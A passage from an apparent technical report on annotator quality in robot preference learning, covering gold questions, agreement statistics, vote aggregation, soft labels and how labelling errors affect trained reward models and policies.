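| 20 | 16 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.006 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.00001 |

A five-question test stops most guessers, but more than half of the annotators who are right only 70% of the time still pass. Even with 20 questions, about a quarter of them pass.

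The effect of a screening test on the data depends on who applies. In a hypothetical group of 100 applicants, 70 are right 90% of the time, 20 are right 70% of the time and ten guess. Without a test, 82% of their labels are correct. A test with one gold question raises this to 84%, five questions raise it to 86% and 20 raise it to 89%. The 20-question test also excludes about three of the 70 good annotators by chance.

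Some studies nevertheless use very short tests. In "Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons", each assignment contained one hidden test question. The researchers rejected the whole assignment, without pay, if the worker got this question wrong or skipped more than three others. Under this rule, a worker who is right 90% of the time loses the pay for one assignment in ten. The researchers had new workers redo the rejected assignments, but accepted all answers in the small final round, regardless of test results.

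*InterSocialBench* (2026), a study of how people want companion robots to behave, required participants to pass at least two of three attention checks among 40 written scenarios. If each check had two possible answers, someone guessing at random would meet this requirement half the time. The final data include all 100 participants. The researchers kept one of them after reviewing a failed check by hand.

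Longer tests leave annotators less time for useful labels. In *QAScore* (2022), people rated questions that software had written about a text, and nine of the 20 items in each assignment only checked the rater. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a person provides. That would mean ten gold questions for someone who judges 100 pairs and 20 for someone who judges 400. The rule comes from tasks such as estimating the price of a product, so it is only a rough guide for comparing robot clips.

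Gold questions can also help researchers decide which annotators to keep. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) simulated 31 workers labelling 1,000 items with two possible answers, and used ten gold questions to estimate each worker's reliability. Selection improved with more gold questions. Ten give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of 13 percentage points for a worker who is right 80% of the time. The best method therefore avoided workers whose estimates were uncertain. It chose fewer than ten workers and got more accurate results than a method that spent the whole budget.

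### What should gold questions ask?

Gold questions are easiest to write when the answer is obvious, as when a robot that walks is paired with one that falls over. The way researchers collect these questions can make them even easier to answer. *SemStyle* (2018), a study of image captions, started with clear examples, revised or removed some questions that workers kept getting wrong, and then added items on which all three annotators had agreed. Each step is sensible, because a disputed answer makes a poor test, but together they remove the difficult cases.

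Easy questions show whether someone is paying attention. In *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025), people judged what a person in a picture was looking at. Seven of the simplest pictures served as attention checks, and participants who passed them all correctly judged about 99.3% of the other pictures of the same difficulty. This figure doesn't measure their accuracy on harder pictures.

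Suppose two annotators are both right on 98% of obvious pairs, but on close pairs one is right 85% of the time and the other 55%, barely better than guessing. If they need 16 of 20 gold questions right to pass, and all 20 are obvious pairs, both will almost certainly pass. If ten are obvious and ten are close, the better annotator passes 98% of the time and the weaker one 46%.

Close pairs make good gold questions only if they have a correct answer. Two neat folds may differ so little that the choice is a matter of taste, and researchers who treated an expert's choice as correct would exclude people for disagreeing. A small collision recorded by the simulator is a safer basis for a gold question, provided annotators are told that collisions count against the robot and can see the collision in the video. Researchers could also use the obvious pairs to exclude people and score the close pairs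 separately to find out which annotators notice details.

Instruction checks are even easier to pass than obvious pairs. In *Controllable Crowd Generation through World-Model Planning* (2026), people judged videos of crowds moving around a robot. One check showed two identical videos with an instruction to select Video B. This catches people who don't read the instruction, but anyone who does can pass without watching either video.

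Annotators can also pass gold questions by cheating. Naderi and Cutler found this in studies where people compared the picture quality of an original video and a processed copy. They invited back 26 workers who had behaved suspiciously and gave them four versions of the same gold questions:

- The first version was the original set.
- In the second, the researchers swapped the two clips.
- In the third, they gave the files random names.
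- In the fourth, they re-encoded the worse-looking clip so that its file was larger than the original's.

Fifteen workers passed the first three versions and failed the fourth, apparently because they had been picking the larger file. The researchers then designed gold questions in which file size did not reveal the answer, and used them to reject 38.8% of submissions in a new study. On a scale from −3 (much worse) to 3 (much better), a kind of compression so light that viewers should hardly notice it scored −1.92 with the old gold questions and −0.09 with the new ones.

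Robot clips can reveal answers in the same way. A video of a robot lying still usually compresses to a smaller file than one of a robot running, and a file name may contain the name of the policy. The crowd videos were given random file names for this reason. Clips should also have similar file sizes where possible.

To check the filter, Naderi and Cutler hid a second set of gold questions in each session and did not use it to reject anyone. Participants who had passed the first set answered the second correctly in 97.5% of cases. A separate set is necessary because some weak annotators pass the first by luck, so their scores on it overstate the quality of their usual work.

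### Repeated pairs and swapped sides

Gold questions need an expert's answer, but researchers can test consistency by showing an annotator any pair of clips twice. If the annotator chooses correctly with probability p, independently each time, the two answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)².

| Annotator | Correct on a gold question | Same answer to a repeated pair |
|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 90% | 82% |
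| Right 70% of the time | 70% | 58% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% |

Repeated pairs can distinguish guessers from good annotators, but hardly from mediocre ones. They also miss anyone who is consistently wrong, such as a person who believes the robot should move left when the task is to move right. Someone who remembers a pair may repeat their answer without watching the clips again.

Consistency checks are also harsh for nearly equal pairs, because a careful annotator may reasonably choose differently the second time. InterSocialBench avoids this problem by using its one repeated item only to review data quality, not to exclude anyone.

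An annotator who always presses "left" will give the same answer every time a comparison is repeated exactly. Swapping the two clips in the repeat exposes this, because "left" now selects the other clip. Swapping doesn't make someone who guesses at random easier to catch, because they pick the same clip half the time either way.

Randomising which clip appears on the left is useful even without repeats. If a new policy's clips always appeared on the left, a few people who always pressed "left" would make that policy look better than it is. When the sides are random, their answers add noise but favour neither policy. Researchers should store the order of each pair, as those who made the crowd videos did, so they can match each answer to the right clip.

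Researchers can randomise which clip appears on the left and count how often each annotator chooses that side. Over 100 pairs, the count should be close to 50, and a count of 65 or more would happen by chance about 0.2% of the time. This check finds people with a strong habit of choosing one side, but not those who press both buttons equally often without watching the clips.

### Response times and faulty playback

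An answer given before the clips have finished is suspicious. In the crowd-video study, the answer buttons stayed inactive until every video had played for at least five seconds, or to the end if it was shorter. This stops people from clicking straight through, but they could still look away from the screen or, with longer videos, answer before the important moment.

Answering slowly is a weak sign of care. In QAScore, raters who passed the quality checks usually took longer than those who failed. But people also get faster with practice. Lyu and colleagues found that participants spent less time per pair, on average, as they labelled more robot clips. A time limit based on the first few pairs would flag some people just as they became skilled. It is better to inspect work done very quickly than to reject it automatically.

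Sometimes a careful annotator sees a faulty video. Naderi and Cutler studied people who worked through a remote desktop, which shows the screen of a computer elsewhere. The connection compresses the video again and can make it stutter. In one test, these participants completely failed to notice severe freezing that other people saw. Annotators working this way might be unable to tell a smooth robot movement from a hesitant one, yet still pass gold questions about whether the robot fell.

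Over six months, Naderi and Cutler detected a remote desktop at least once for 68% of 1,834 Mechanical Turk workers, but in a similar study on Prolific, for only 3% of 3,180 participants. They built a short test that uses the share of video frames lost during playback and two comparisons between a freezing video and a smooth one. Of the people this test accepted, 86% were not using a remote desktop. But it also rejected about 35% of the people who had a normal connection, so a project with few annotators might prefer to ask rejected annotators to fix the playback and try again.

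### Correcting annotators during the work

Checks that researchers apply only at the end can remove bad labels but not prevent them. FARPLS shows its consistency messages immediately, but bases each one on a single repeated pair. By the calculation above, someone who guesses between two clips would receive praise half the time, while someone who is right 90% of the time would be told to rest after 18% of the repeats. A message based on the last five repeats would be more reliable, but FARPLS would need about 50 new pairs to collect that many.

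Researchers can also review the work themselves and explain mistakes to annotators. For *VQA Therapy* (2023), a study in which people marked parts of images, researchers inspected ten random assignments from each of 20 workers and gave feedback where necessary. Twelve workers passed the first review, 18 had passed by the second, and all 20 had passed by the third. Excluding everyone who did not pass the first review would have removed eight workers who could learn the task.

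This took a lot of effort, since the three rounds required inspecting 600 assignments. Later, the researchers used software to find workers who gave certain unusual answers more than 1.25 times as often as the average, and inspected at least ten recent assignments from each. A robotics project could do the same with "equal" and "can't tell" answers. An annotator who gives these answers unusually often may be avoiding difficult decisions or may have received more pairs in which the clips look alike, so someone has to watch the clips to find out which.

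Much larger projects need more automatic checks. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes collecting preferences between pieces of text. During training, 9.4% of the tasks were attention tests, and annotators had to explain every choice in writing. Later they explained 28% of their choices. An explanation that doesn't match the text shows that the annotator hasn't read it, although a vague one such as "this is clearer" fits almost any pair. The researchers mainly gave annotators extra guidance, but removed more than 350 who failed several checks.

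They also looked at results for whole groups of 500 annotators who shared a country and language. If most of a group fails the same question, the cause may be a bad translation, and removing individual annotators would not fix it.

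## How far do annotators agree, and what should be done when they do not?

Two annotators who pass every check can still choose different clips. One may have made a mistake, the clips may be almost equally good, or the two may want different things from a robot. Researchers measure how often annotators disagree by having several people judge the same clips independently.

### Agreement, unanimity and kappa

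Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same answer. With three or more annotators, researchers can average this figure over every pair. They can also report unanimity, the share of items to which all annotators give the same answer. Unanimity usually falls as more annotators are added, so a figure for three annotators can't be compared directly with one for five.

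For R2S-Eval, Wang and colleagues collected human answers to check the judgements of their vision-language models. Three people watched 200 pairs of simulated robot videos and had to pick the better video in each, with no option for a tie. They were unanimous on 157 pairs (78.5%) and split two to one on the other 43. In a two-to-one split, only one of the three possible pairings of annotators agrees, so the average agreement between two annotators is

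0.785 × 1 + 0.215 × 1/3 = 0.857

or 85.7%. Kappa, the chance-corrected measure used earlier, is calculated as follows:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both answers are equally common, two annotators guessing at those rates would agree half the time, and kappa is (0.857 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.71. Equal shares are a reasonable assumption because the researchers randomised which video was A and which was B. If annotators had chosen A 80% of the time, chance agreement would be 68%, and the same 85.7% agreement would give a kappa of 0.55.

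The number of possible answers also affects agreement, as two results from one paper show. In *RobotAPO*, Li, Jing and colleagues (2026) had pairs of annotators check software-generated robot videos for physical errors, such as a gripper passing through an object. For the main dataset, annotators chose from seven labels: five kinds of failure, "no visible failure" and "uncertain". In a smaller test, annotators judged only whether a video showed a local physical failure. *RobotAPO* reports Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does.

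| | Seven labels | Two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 12,935 | 128 |
| Percentage agreement | 81.8% | 89.8% |
| Chance agreement implied by alpha | 16% | 59% |
| Alpha | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The two-label question has the higher percentage agreement but the lower alpha, because more of that agreement is due to chance.

### Why do recent figures differ so much?

In *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one annotator judged 6,500 attempts by a simulated kitchen robot, one at a time, deciding whether each had succeeded at a short action such as closing a door or putting down a mug. A second annotator relabelled a random 1,000 of these attempts and gave the same answer for 95.4% of them. About 58% of all the attempts were successes, so chance agreement is about 51% and kappa is about 0.91.

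Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Robot World Models*, report a kappa of only about 0.4 among eight experts in computer vision, machine learning and robotics. The experts judged videos made by software that predicts what a robot's cameras will see as it moves. They watched two predicted videos, each about 11 seconds long, next to the real recording. They chose the prediction that was more realistic and closer to the recording, or skipped the pair if they could not judge it fairly.

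| Study | What people judged | Question | Agreement between two people | Kappa or alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Simulation | Did the robot succeed? | 95.4% | 0.91 |
| Wang and colleagues, first set | Simulation | Which attempt is better? | 85.7% | 0.71 |
| Wang and colleagues, second set | Simulation matched to a real robot | Which attempt is better? | 86.7% | 0.73 |
| Li and colleagues | Generated video | Which kind of failure, if any? | 81.8% | 0.78 |
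| Bardhan and colleagues | Generated video | Which prediction is better? | Not reported | About 0.4 |

None of these people judged recordings of a real robot's attempts. The real recording in the last study served only as a reference. The table therefore gives only a rough idea of the agreement to expect on real clips, where poor lighting or a hidden gripper might lower it.

The questions the annotators were asked probably explain much of the difference in agreement. Whether a cupboard door is shut has a correct answer, and the annotators for PROVE followed a written standard for each verdict. They saw the end of each attempt from three cameras and could replay the whole attempt if they were unsure. The annotators for R2S-Eval had to weigh smoothness, continuity, task completion and control of force, and their instructions did not rank these criteria. Two careful people could therefore choose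 differently when one attempt was smoother and the other completed more of the task.

Agreement also depends on the choice of clips, and a team could raise its figure considerably just by including more pairs with an obvious winner. Each R2S-Eval set contained 67 pairs in which one robot succeeded and the other failed, and 133 in which both succeeded or both failed. If the annotators were unanimous on all 67, the 43 disputes in the first set would all fall among the other 133 pairs. For those pairs, unanimity would be 68%, agreement between two people 78% and kappa 0.57. Unanimity across the whole second set was 80.0%, but with 200 pairs in each set, the difference of 1.5 percentage points from the first could easily be chance.

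Bardhan and colleagues' low kappa is the hardest to interpret, since they don't say which version of kappa they used or how many pairs had more than one judge. Their experts preferred the new model's video in 174 of 217 votes, or 80%. If they calculated kappa from the answers "A" and "B", with the videos placed in random order, a kappa of 0.4 means that two people agreed about 70% of the time. If they calculated it from which model won, chance agreement is already 68%, so the same kappa means about 81% agreement. Either way, the experts clearly preferred the new model overall. Disagreement about individual pairs matters less when the aim is to rank two models than when every answer becomes a training label.

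Agreement between people can also be used as a standard for judging software. The eight vision-language models in R2S-Eval matched the human majority on an average of 82.9% of pairs in the first set and 90.9% in the second (the paper prints 91.9%, but its eight individual results average 90.9%). A human annotator matched the majority on 92.8% and 93.3% of pairs, helped by the fact that their own vote counted towards it. The models came close to people only on the second set. PROVE's automatic judge matched the first annotator's labels in 96.8% of attempts, slightly more often than the second annotator did. A higher score would be hard to interpret, because some of the remaining differences are probably mistakes or borderline decisions in the labels.

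### Should several people judge each pair?

The simplest remedy for disagreement is to collect an odd number of answers and take the majority. Suppose each annotator is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The error rate falls from 20% to 10.4%, but each pair needs three times as many judgements. The table shows what a project could get from 3,000 judgements, with information measured in bits, as in the earlier sections.

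| Use of the budget | Pairs labelled | Right | Wrong | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement per pair | 3,000 | 2,400 | 600 | 834 bits |
| Three per pair, keeping only the majority | 1,000 | 896 | 104 | 518 bits |
| Three per pair, keeping every vote | 1,000 | 896 | 104 | 594 bits |

Labelling new pairs gives the most information, provided that new clips cost nothing and the training method can cope with the extra wrong labels. Simulator clips are nearly free, but clips from a real robot are not. If a new pair costs more than about 1.3 times the price of one judgement, collecting three judgements per pair gives more information for the money than collecting one, even if the software keeps only the majority label.

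The third row contains more information than the second because the majority answer doesn't show how close the vote was. In this example, a unanimous answer is right 98.5% of the time, but a two-to-one majority is right only 80% of the time, which is no better than asking one person. Storing both as "first clip better" loses this difference in reliability.

A project that needs just the majority answer can save money by asking a third person only when the first two disagree, which gives the same majority as asking three people every time. Two people who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of pairs, so this takes 2.32 judgements per pair on average instead of three.

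These calculations assume that each annotator is right more often than not and that annotators make mistakes independently. Either assumption may not hold for robot clips. A misleading camera angle can fool every annotator, and their unanimous vote would then make the wrong label look trustworthy. If a pair of clips misleads 60% of people, a single annotator is right 40% of the time, but a majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

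A project that collects only one label for most pairs should still have several people judge some pairs to measure agreement. With 200 shared pairs and agreement near 80%, the standard error is about three percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem with the instructions.

### Sending disputes to a panel

In adjudication, somebody else reviews the items on which annotators disagree. The two annotators for RobotAPO made 25,870 judgements in total without seeing each other's answers, and a panel then decided the 2,356 videos on which they differed. Three independent annotators would have made 38,805 judgements, and with seven labels to choose from, all three could still have given different answers for the same video.

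A panel can discuss what happened and rewatch the important moment, so it should handle difficult clips better than a third vote. But the panel reviews only disputed clips, so if both annotators miss the same collision, it never sees the clip. Sending the panel a small random sample of clips on which annotators agreed would show how often this happens.

Some disputes may not be worth resolving. When a generated video contained several failures, annotators recorded the most severe and noticeable one, so two people could see the same failures but record different labels because they disagreed about which was worst. Li and colleagues trained their video generator only on preferences for real, successful recordings over generated videos with failures. They used the kind of failure to balance the training data, but it did not change which video was preferred. The panel was therefore needed to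 settle the preference only where one annotator saw a failure and the other didn't, or where somebody was uncertain.

Disagreements between two automatic judges can also show where human review is needed. Lyu and colleagues ran four policies from the same 6,500 starting situations and compared PROVE's verdicts with the simulator's built-in success checks. The two differed on 8,677 of the 26,000 attempts. Annotators reviewed all of these without seeing either verdict and agreed with PROVE on 95.4%.

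The simulator's check had accepted, for example, a mug lying on its side under a coffee dispenser. Researchers should therefore be careful about using a simulator's success record to settle disputes between people. The review covered only a third of the attempts, so it could not reveal mistakes that PROVE and the simulator had both made in the other 17,323.

### Giving reliable annotators more weight

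A majority vote counts everyone equally, even if one annotator is much more accurate than the others. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each person's accuracy without knowing any correct answers. Applied to robot clips, it works as follows:

1. Several annotators judge overlapping sets of pairs.
2. The software takes the majority answer as a first guess at the correct one.
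3. It estimates each annotator's error rate from how often they differ from that guess.
4. It estimates the correct answers again, giving more weight to annotators with lower error rates.
5. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose the software estimates that one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first prefers clip A, and the other two prefer clip B. If the errors are independent and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are

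(0.9 / 0.1) / ((0.6 / 0.4) × (0.6 / 0.4)) = 9 / 2.25 = 4

so A has an 80% chance of being correct, although it lost the vote by two to one. The full method estimates a separate error rate for each possible answer. It can therefore recognise someone who is accurate when choosing a clip but presses "equal" too often.

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) combines a related method with preference-based reinforcement learning. In tests with simulated crowds, it usually led to better policies than a majority vote, especially when some annotators were much more reliable than others. Weighting helps little when annotators are equally reliable.

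All such methods need people to judge the same pairs, which requires some of the extra spending calculated above. They also need enough answers from each person to estimate that person's reliability. Gold questions can help because their answers do not depend on the crowd.

More seriously, the standard method treats every disagreement as an error. Suppose nine annotators prefer a fast robot and a tenth always prefers a gentle one. The software will rate the tenth annotator as unreliable and give their answers very little weight, or even count them as evidence for the opposite choice. This is sensible when annotators are judging whether a cup fell over, but it discards a valid preference when they are judging how a robot should hand over the cup.

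### Keeping the split as a soft label

Researchers can also train on a disagreement without resolving it. If two of three annotators prefer the first clip, a majority vote gives the label (1, 0), while a soft label keeps the split as (0.67, 0.33). The loss described at the start of the report works with either kind of label.

With the majority label, training keeps pushing the first clip's score further above the second's, because the loss always falls as the gap grows. With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability that the first clip is better is 2/3, which corresponds to a score difference of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the difference exceeds that, training reduces it, so the reward model learns only a modest preference for the first clip.

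Entering the three answers as three separate comparisons has the same effect as calculating a soft label, because their losses add up to three times the soft label's loss. A project can therefore store the individual answers, with a code for each annotator, and decide later how to combine them.

But three votes give only a rough estimate of how divided opinion is. If the public were evenly split over two clips, three randomly chosen people would still all agree a quarter of the time.

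A soft label also doesn't show why people disagreed. Three people who hesitated between two similar clips can produce the same label as two who strongly wanted speed and one who strongly wanted care. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both splits imply a small difference in quality. If 60% of answers favour a fast movement and 40% a gentle one, the reward model learns a modest advantage for speed, but the policy is trained to maximise reward and may still move fast every time. The minority's answers may then have no effect on what the robot does, even though the soft label includes them.

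### What is lost when disputed pairs are dropped?

Training only on pairs with a unanimous answer gives more accurate labels but discards many pairs that the majority labelled correctly. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time, 98.5% of unanimous labels are correct, compared with 89.6% of majority labels. Out of 1,000 pairs, however, the project would discard 480, and the majority would have been right about 384 of them.

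Discarding pairs on which annotators disagree also removes more close pairs than obvious ones. Suppose a dataset contains 100 obvious pairs, which each person judges correctly 98% of the time, and 100 close pairs, for which the figure is 65%. Three people would be unanimous on about 94 of the obvious pairs and 32 of the close ones, so the share of close pairs would fall from a half to a quarter. This is a problem late in training, when most attempts succeed and the reward model has to distinguish good behaviour from slightly better behaviour.

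Dropping disputed comparisons affects minority views even more. Suppose 80% of people prefer a gentle handover and 20% a fast one, and everyone answers without error. Three randomly chosen people compare a gentle clip with a fast one.

| Treatment of the answers | Share of labels that favour the fast clip |
|---|---|
| Keep every individual answer | 20% |
| Take the majority of three | 10.4% |
| Keep only unanimous pairs | 1.5% |

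These calculations are the same as for annotators who are wrong 20% of the time. Filtering by agreement removes minority preferences as effectively as mistakes, because it provides no way to distinguish them. In the filtered data, a preference held by one person in five looks like an occasional mistake.

Software can also drop close pairs before anyone judges them, with similar risks. In another experiment, Li and colleagues had a classifier order the two generated videos in each pair by how likely they were to contain physical errors. They then dropped the 2,935 pairs with the most similar scores, out of 12,935. When people checked 100 of the remaining pairs, they agreed with the classifier's order 84.5% of the time, so dropping the closest pairs had not removed all the disagreement.

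It makes sense to drop a clip if the video froze or the robot was out of sight, because nobody could have judged it properly, but disagreement alone is not a good reason. Li and colleagues excluded generated videos from the main dataset that showed no visible failure or were too unclear to label reliably, and they sent disputes to the panel. Dropping disputed pairs also makes sense when researchers need gold questions with obvious answers, or when a factual question remains unsettled after a second look.

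If researchers keep only unanimous pairs in a test set, the reward model will seem more accurate than it is, because this removes the hardest pairs. They can instead keep all the pairs and report accuracy separately for unanimous and disputed ones. Papers should also report annotator agreement before any filtering.

### Is it a mistake or a matter of taste?

The right remedy depends on why annotators disagree, and showing the same pair of clips to the same person twice can help identify the cause. If all annotators share one standard and disagree only because of independent mistakes, they should contradict their own earlier answers about as often as they contradict each other. If they are consistent with themselves but not with others, the disagreement comes from a lasting difference between them.

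| Same person, repeated pair | Two different people | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% agreement | 90% agreement | A shared standard and few slips |
| 70% agreement | 70% agreement | Many slips, or clips that are nearly equal |
| 90% agreement | 70% agreement | Different tastes, or different readings of the instructions |

Extra votes help in the second case, but in the third they only show more precisely how many people are on each side. Repeats should be far apart, and they can't separate taste from a stable misunderstanding. To tell these apart, researchers can explain the disputed rule again and see whether the annotator changes their answer, or ask what they based it on.

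*RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) used repeated questions to measure annotators' consistency in a study of what people want robots to do in social situations. Ten people looked at 1,800 still images and chose from five written descriptions of what a robot could do in each. All the options were meant to be socially acceptable, and people could select several. Each person unknowingly answered 20 of the scenarios twice, and the researchers gave people with more consistent answers more weight in the final scores. Unlike weighting by agreement with the crowd, this doesn't penalise people for unusual but stable preferences. However, 20 repeats give only rough weights. If each repeated answer were scored as either a match or a mismatch, the estimate for someone who matches 80% of the time would have a standard error of about nine percentage points.

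The ten people often made different choices, but Zhang and colleagues had picked them from 20 volunteers because their answers to a questionnaire about personality and attitudes to robots differed most. An ordinary group could disagree less.

There is some evidence that the differences were more than noise. Language models that also process images predicted a person's choices better after seeing 20 of that person's earlier answers, which would not have helped if the answers were random. But those answers could also have taught the models something that applies to everybody, such as how many options people usually select. Giving the models another person's answers instead would show how much of the improvement is personal.

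Personality was a less reliable guide. Across all 45 pairings of the ten people, pairs with similar trust in robots tended to make similar choices, while pairs with similar extraversion tended to differ. With so few people, these patterns may not hold elsewhere. Researchers who want to know someone's preferences should ask about the robot's behaviour instead of guessing from a personality test.

Asking about success and preference separately can prevent some of the confusion. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, define a preference as a requirement for how a robot reaches a goal, while the goal itself stays the same. Their benchmark contains 37 examples, all in simulation:

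- Eight concern the movement, such as keeping away from a certain object.
- Fourteen concern a skill, such as putting down a mug with its handle facing outwards.
- Fifteen come from a description of the user. A robot working for someone who wants to protect the table, for example, should put the mug on a coaster.

A single question about which clip is better mixes disagreements about fact with disagreements about preference. An adjudicator can settle whether the mug is standing on the table, but two people who disagree about where its handle should point may both be right.

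The researchers wrote the preferences in this benchmark, so the benchmark doesn't show how often real users would disagree. Fifteen people rated how plausible the preferences were in real life and gave them an average of 8.35 out of 10. That makes them reasonable examples, but the ratings don't measure how common the preferences are.

When tastes really differ, the robot can follow each person's preference instead of an average. In LIBERO-PeRM, the policy receives the user's preference as text along with the task, so it can use a coaster for one person and not for another. Existing policies mostly struggled to follow these preferences until the researchers trained them on demonstrations of the preferred behaviour, and conflicting preferences remained difficult even then. Kharyal and colleagues instead trained a separate reward model for each person. Neither solution works for a robot that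 has to behave the same way towards everyone, such as one carrying crates through a shared workshop. Somebody then has to decide whose preference it follows, and the individual answers at least show how many people would have chosen differently.

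## How much do labelling errors harm the trained robot?

Gold questions, extra votes and expert panels are worth their cost only if cleaner labels make the robot behave better. One way to test this is to compare human labels with labels from a scripted annotator, which never contradicts the reward function.

In Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, human answers were at worst half as efficient as scripted ones, so 700 human answers were about as useful as 350 scripted ones. On the Ant task, human answers did better than scripted ones because annotators were told to favour a robot that stood upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped the robot less.

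An answer that departs from the reward function can help the robot learn. In the racing game Enduro, players have to overtake other cars, but an untrained policy rarely does this by chance, so it learns little from the game's score. People tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, whereas a scripted annotator that judged clips by score would have called many of them equal. The policy trained on people's answers beat one trained on the actual score.

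### The learning algorithm can matter as much as the labels

Yuan and colleagues found that the effect of using crowd labels in their nine walking and running tasks depended heavily on the training method. They combined three offline algorithms (IQL, CQL and TD3BC) with two kinds of reward model: a simple network that scores each time step separately, and a transformer that takes earlier steps into account. The table shows scores averaged over three training runs, where 100 is expert performance.

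| Algorithm | Original reward | Scripted labels, simple model | Crowd labels, simple model | Scripted labels, transformer | Crowd labels, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| CQL | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 71.8 |

The source of the labels hardly mattered with IQL. With TD3BC, crowd labels did much worse than scripted ones when the reward model was simple, but better when it was a transformer. In one of the nine tasks, the same crowd labels gave TD3BC a score of 26 with the simple model and 84 with the transformer. A team that tested only one of these combinations could blame its annotators for a weakness in its software. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) also found that the effect depends on the method. Two of its three methods performed about as well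 with scripted labels as with human ones, while the third did much worse.

The scores also favour scripted labels, because the same formula produces those labels and grades the final policy. If crowd workers prefer a steadier walk to a faster one, a policy that follows their preference scores lower. The driving tasks avoid this problem because Yuan and colleagues graded them by whether the car succeeded. Average success was 71% with crowd labels, 63% with scripted labels and 70% with the original reward. They also found that the policies trained on crowd labels drove more cautiously and kept to the rules more.

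In each of five Atari games, policies trained on 2,000 comparisons had a higher average score with crowd labels than with scripted labels. In three of the games, the gap was much smaller than the variation between runs. The relative gap was largest in Breakout, where the policy scored 33.5 with crowd labels, 3.0 with scripted labels and 79.9 with the original reward.

Offline training can also hide the effect of bad labels. Offline algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, so if the recordings are decent, the policy may do well even with a wrong reward. D4RL, the collection that supplied Yuan and colleagues' walking and running tasks, has this problem, so Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran most of their tests in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* on other data.

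### Which mistakes do the most damage?

To test mistakes one at a time, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, gave scripted annotators specific faults:

- **Random mistakes.** The program reverses 10% of its answers.
- **Noisy choices.** It picks a clip with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry model, so it makes most of its mistakes on close pairs.
- **Skips.** It gives no answer if both clips earn very little reward.
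- **Ties.** It answers "equal" if the clips earn nearly the same reward.
- **Favouring recent events.** It gives each time step 10% less weight than the one after it.

The limits for skips and ties rise as the robot improves. If the policy earns 400 points in 1,000 steps, a 50-step clip earns 20 on average. The program labels two clips a tie when they differ by less than a tenth of that, or 2 points.

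Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. Both often performed poorly when the labels contained random mistakes or noisy choices. On Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot, skips and ties led to better policies than perfect answers did. A perfect annotator names a winner even when the difference is tiny, and training on that label pushes the two clips' scores apart as if one were clearly better. Ties avoid this, which may be why they helped.

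*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports PEBBLE's results with several of these faults and with more frequent mistakes. The first two columns show the average reward, and the last two show how often a robot arm succeeded.

| Annotator | Walker | Quadruped | Pressing a button | Hammering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Skips | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Calls ties | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
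| Favours recent events | 763 | 623 | 99.8% | 48% |
| Wrong 30% of the time | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |

The results vary so much between runs that many of the smaller differences could be chance, but the damage from frequent labelling errors is much larger. At a 10% error rate, PEBBLE still scored 749 on Walker and pressed the button 93% of the time. At 30% it did far worse, although Cheng and colleagues gave it two to four times as many labels.

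The annotator that favoured recent events did surprisingly little harm. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight, so this annotator nearly ignores the beginning. That probably matters little when a robot walks steadily, because the end of the clip looks much like the rest. It would matter more if the robot broke a cup at the start and then worked neatly.

### Why more labels cure some errors and not others

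The effects of random labelling mistakes tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but those of a consistent bias do not, because it pushes the reward model the same way every time.

Suppose one fifth of all pairs show a fast attempt with a small collision and a slower attempt without one, and the slower attempt should win. Two groups of annotators each label 80% of all pairs correctly. The first group makes mistakes at random. The second never notices the collisions, so it picks the faster attempt in all of those pairs and labels the rest correctly.

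| Total labels | Labels on collision pairs | Chance that most of these are wrong, random mistakes | Chance that most of these are wrong, missed collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 5.8% | 100% |
| 100 | 20 | 0.06% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 200 | Practically zero | 100% |

With the first group, the reward model will almost certainly learn that collisions are bad once it has enough labels, but it will underestimate how bad they are because one label in five favours the collision. With the second group, it learns to score the fast attempt higher despite the collision, and further labels strengthen that error. Both groups have the same overall accuracy, so a team that measures only accuracy cannot tell which problem it has. Gold questions that include collisions would reveal the difference.

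*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tests random error using 300,000 simulated comparisons, with 33.6% of the answers changed by noise. The results followed the same general trend as with perfect labels, but less closely, and the paper's theory predicts this trend only with a larger number of comparisons. These findings would not apply to the missed collisions.

### Detecting suspect labels during training

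Researchers have tried to make reward models less sensitive to labelling errors. A simple method is to soften every label, for example by replacing (1, 0) with (0.95, 0.05). Lee and colleagues found that this barely helped, and Cheng and colleagues found the same at a 30% error rate.

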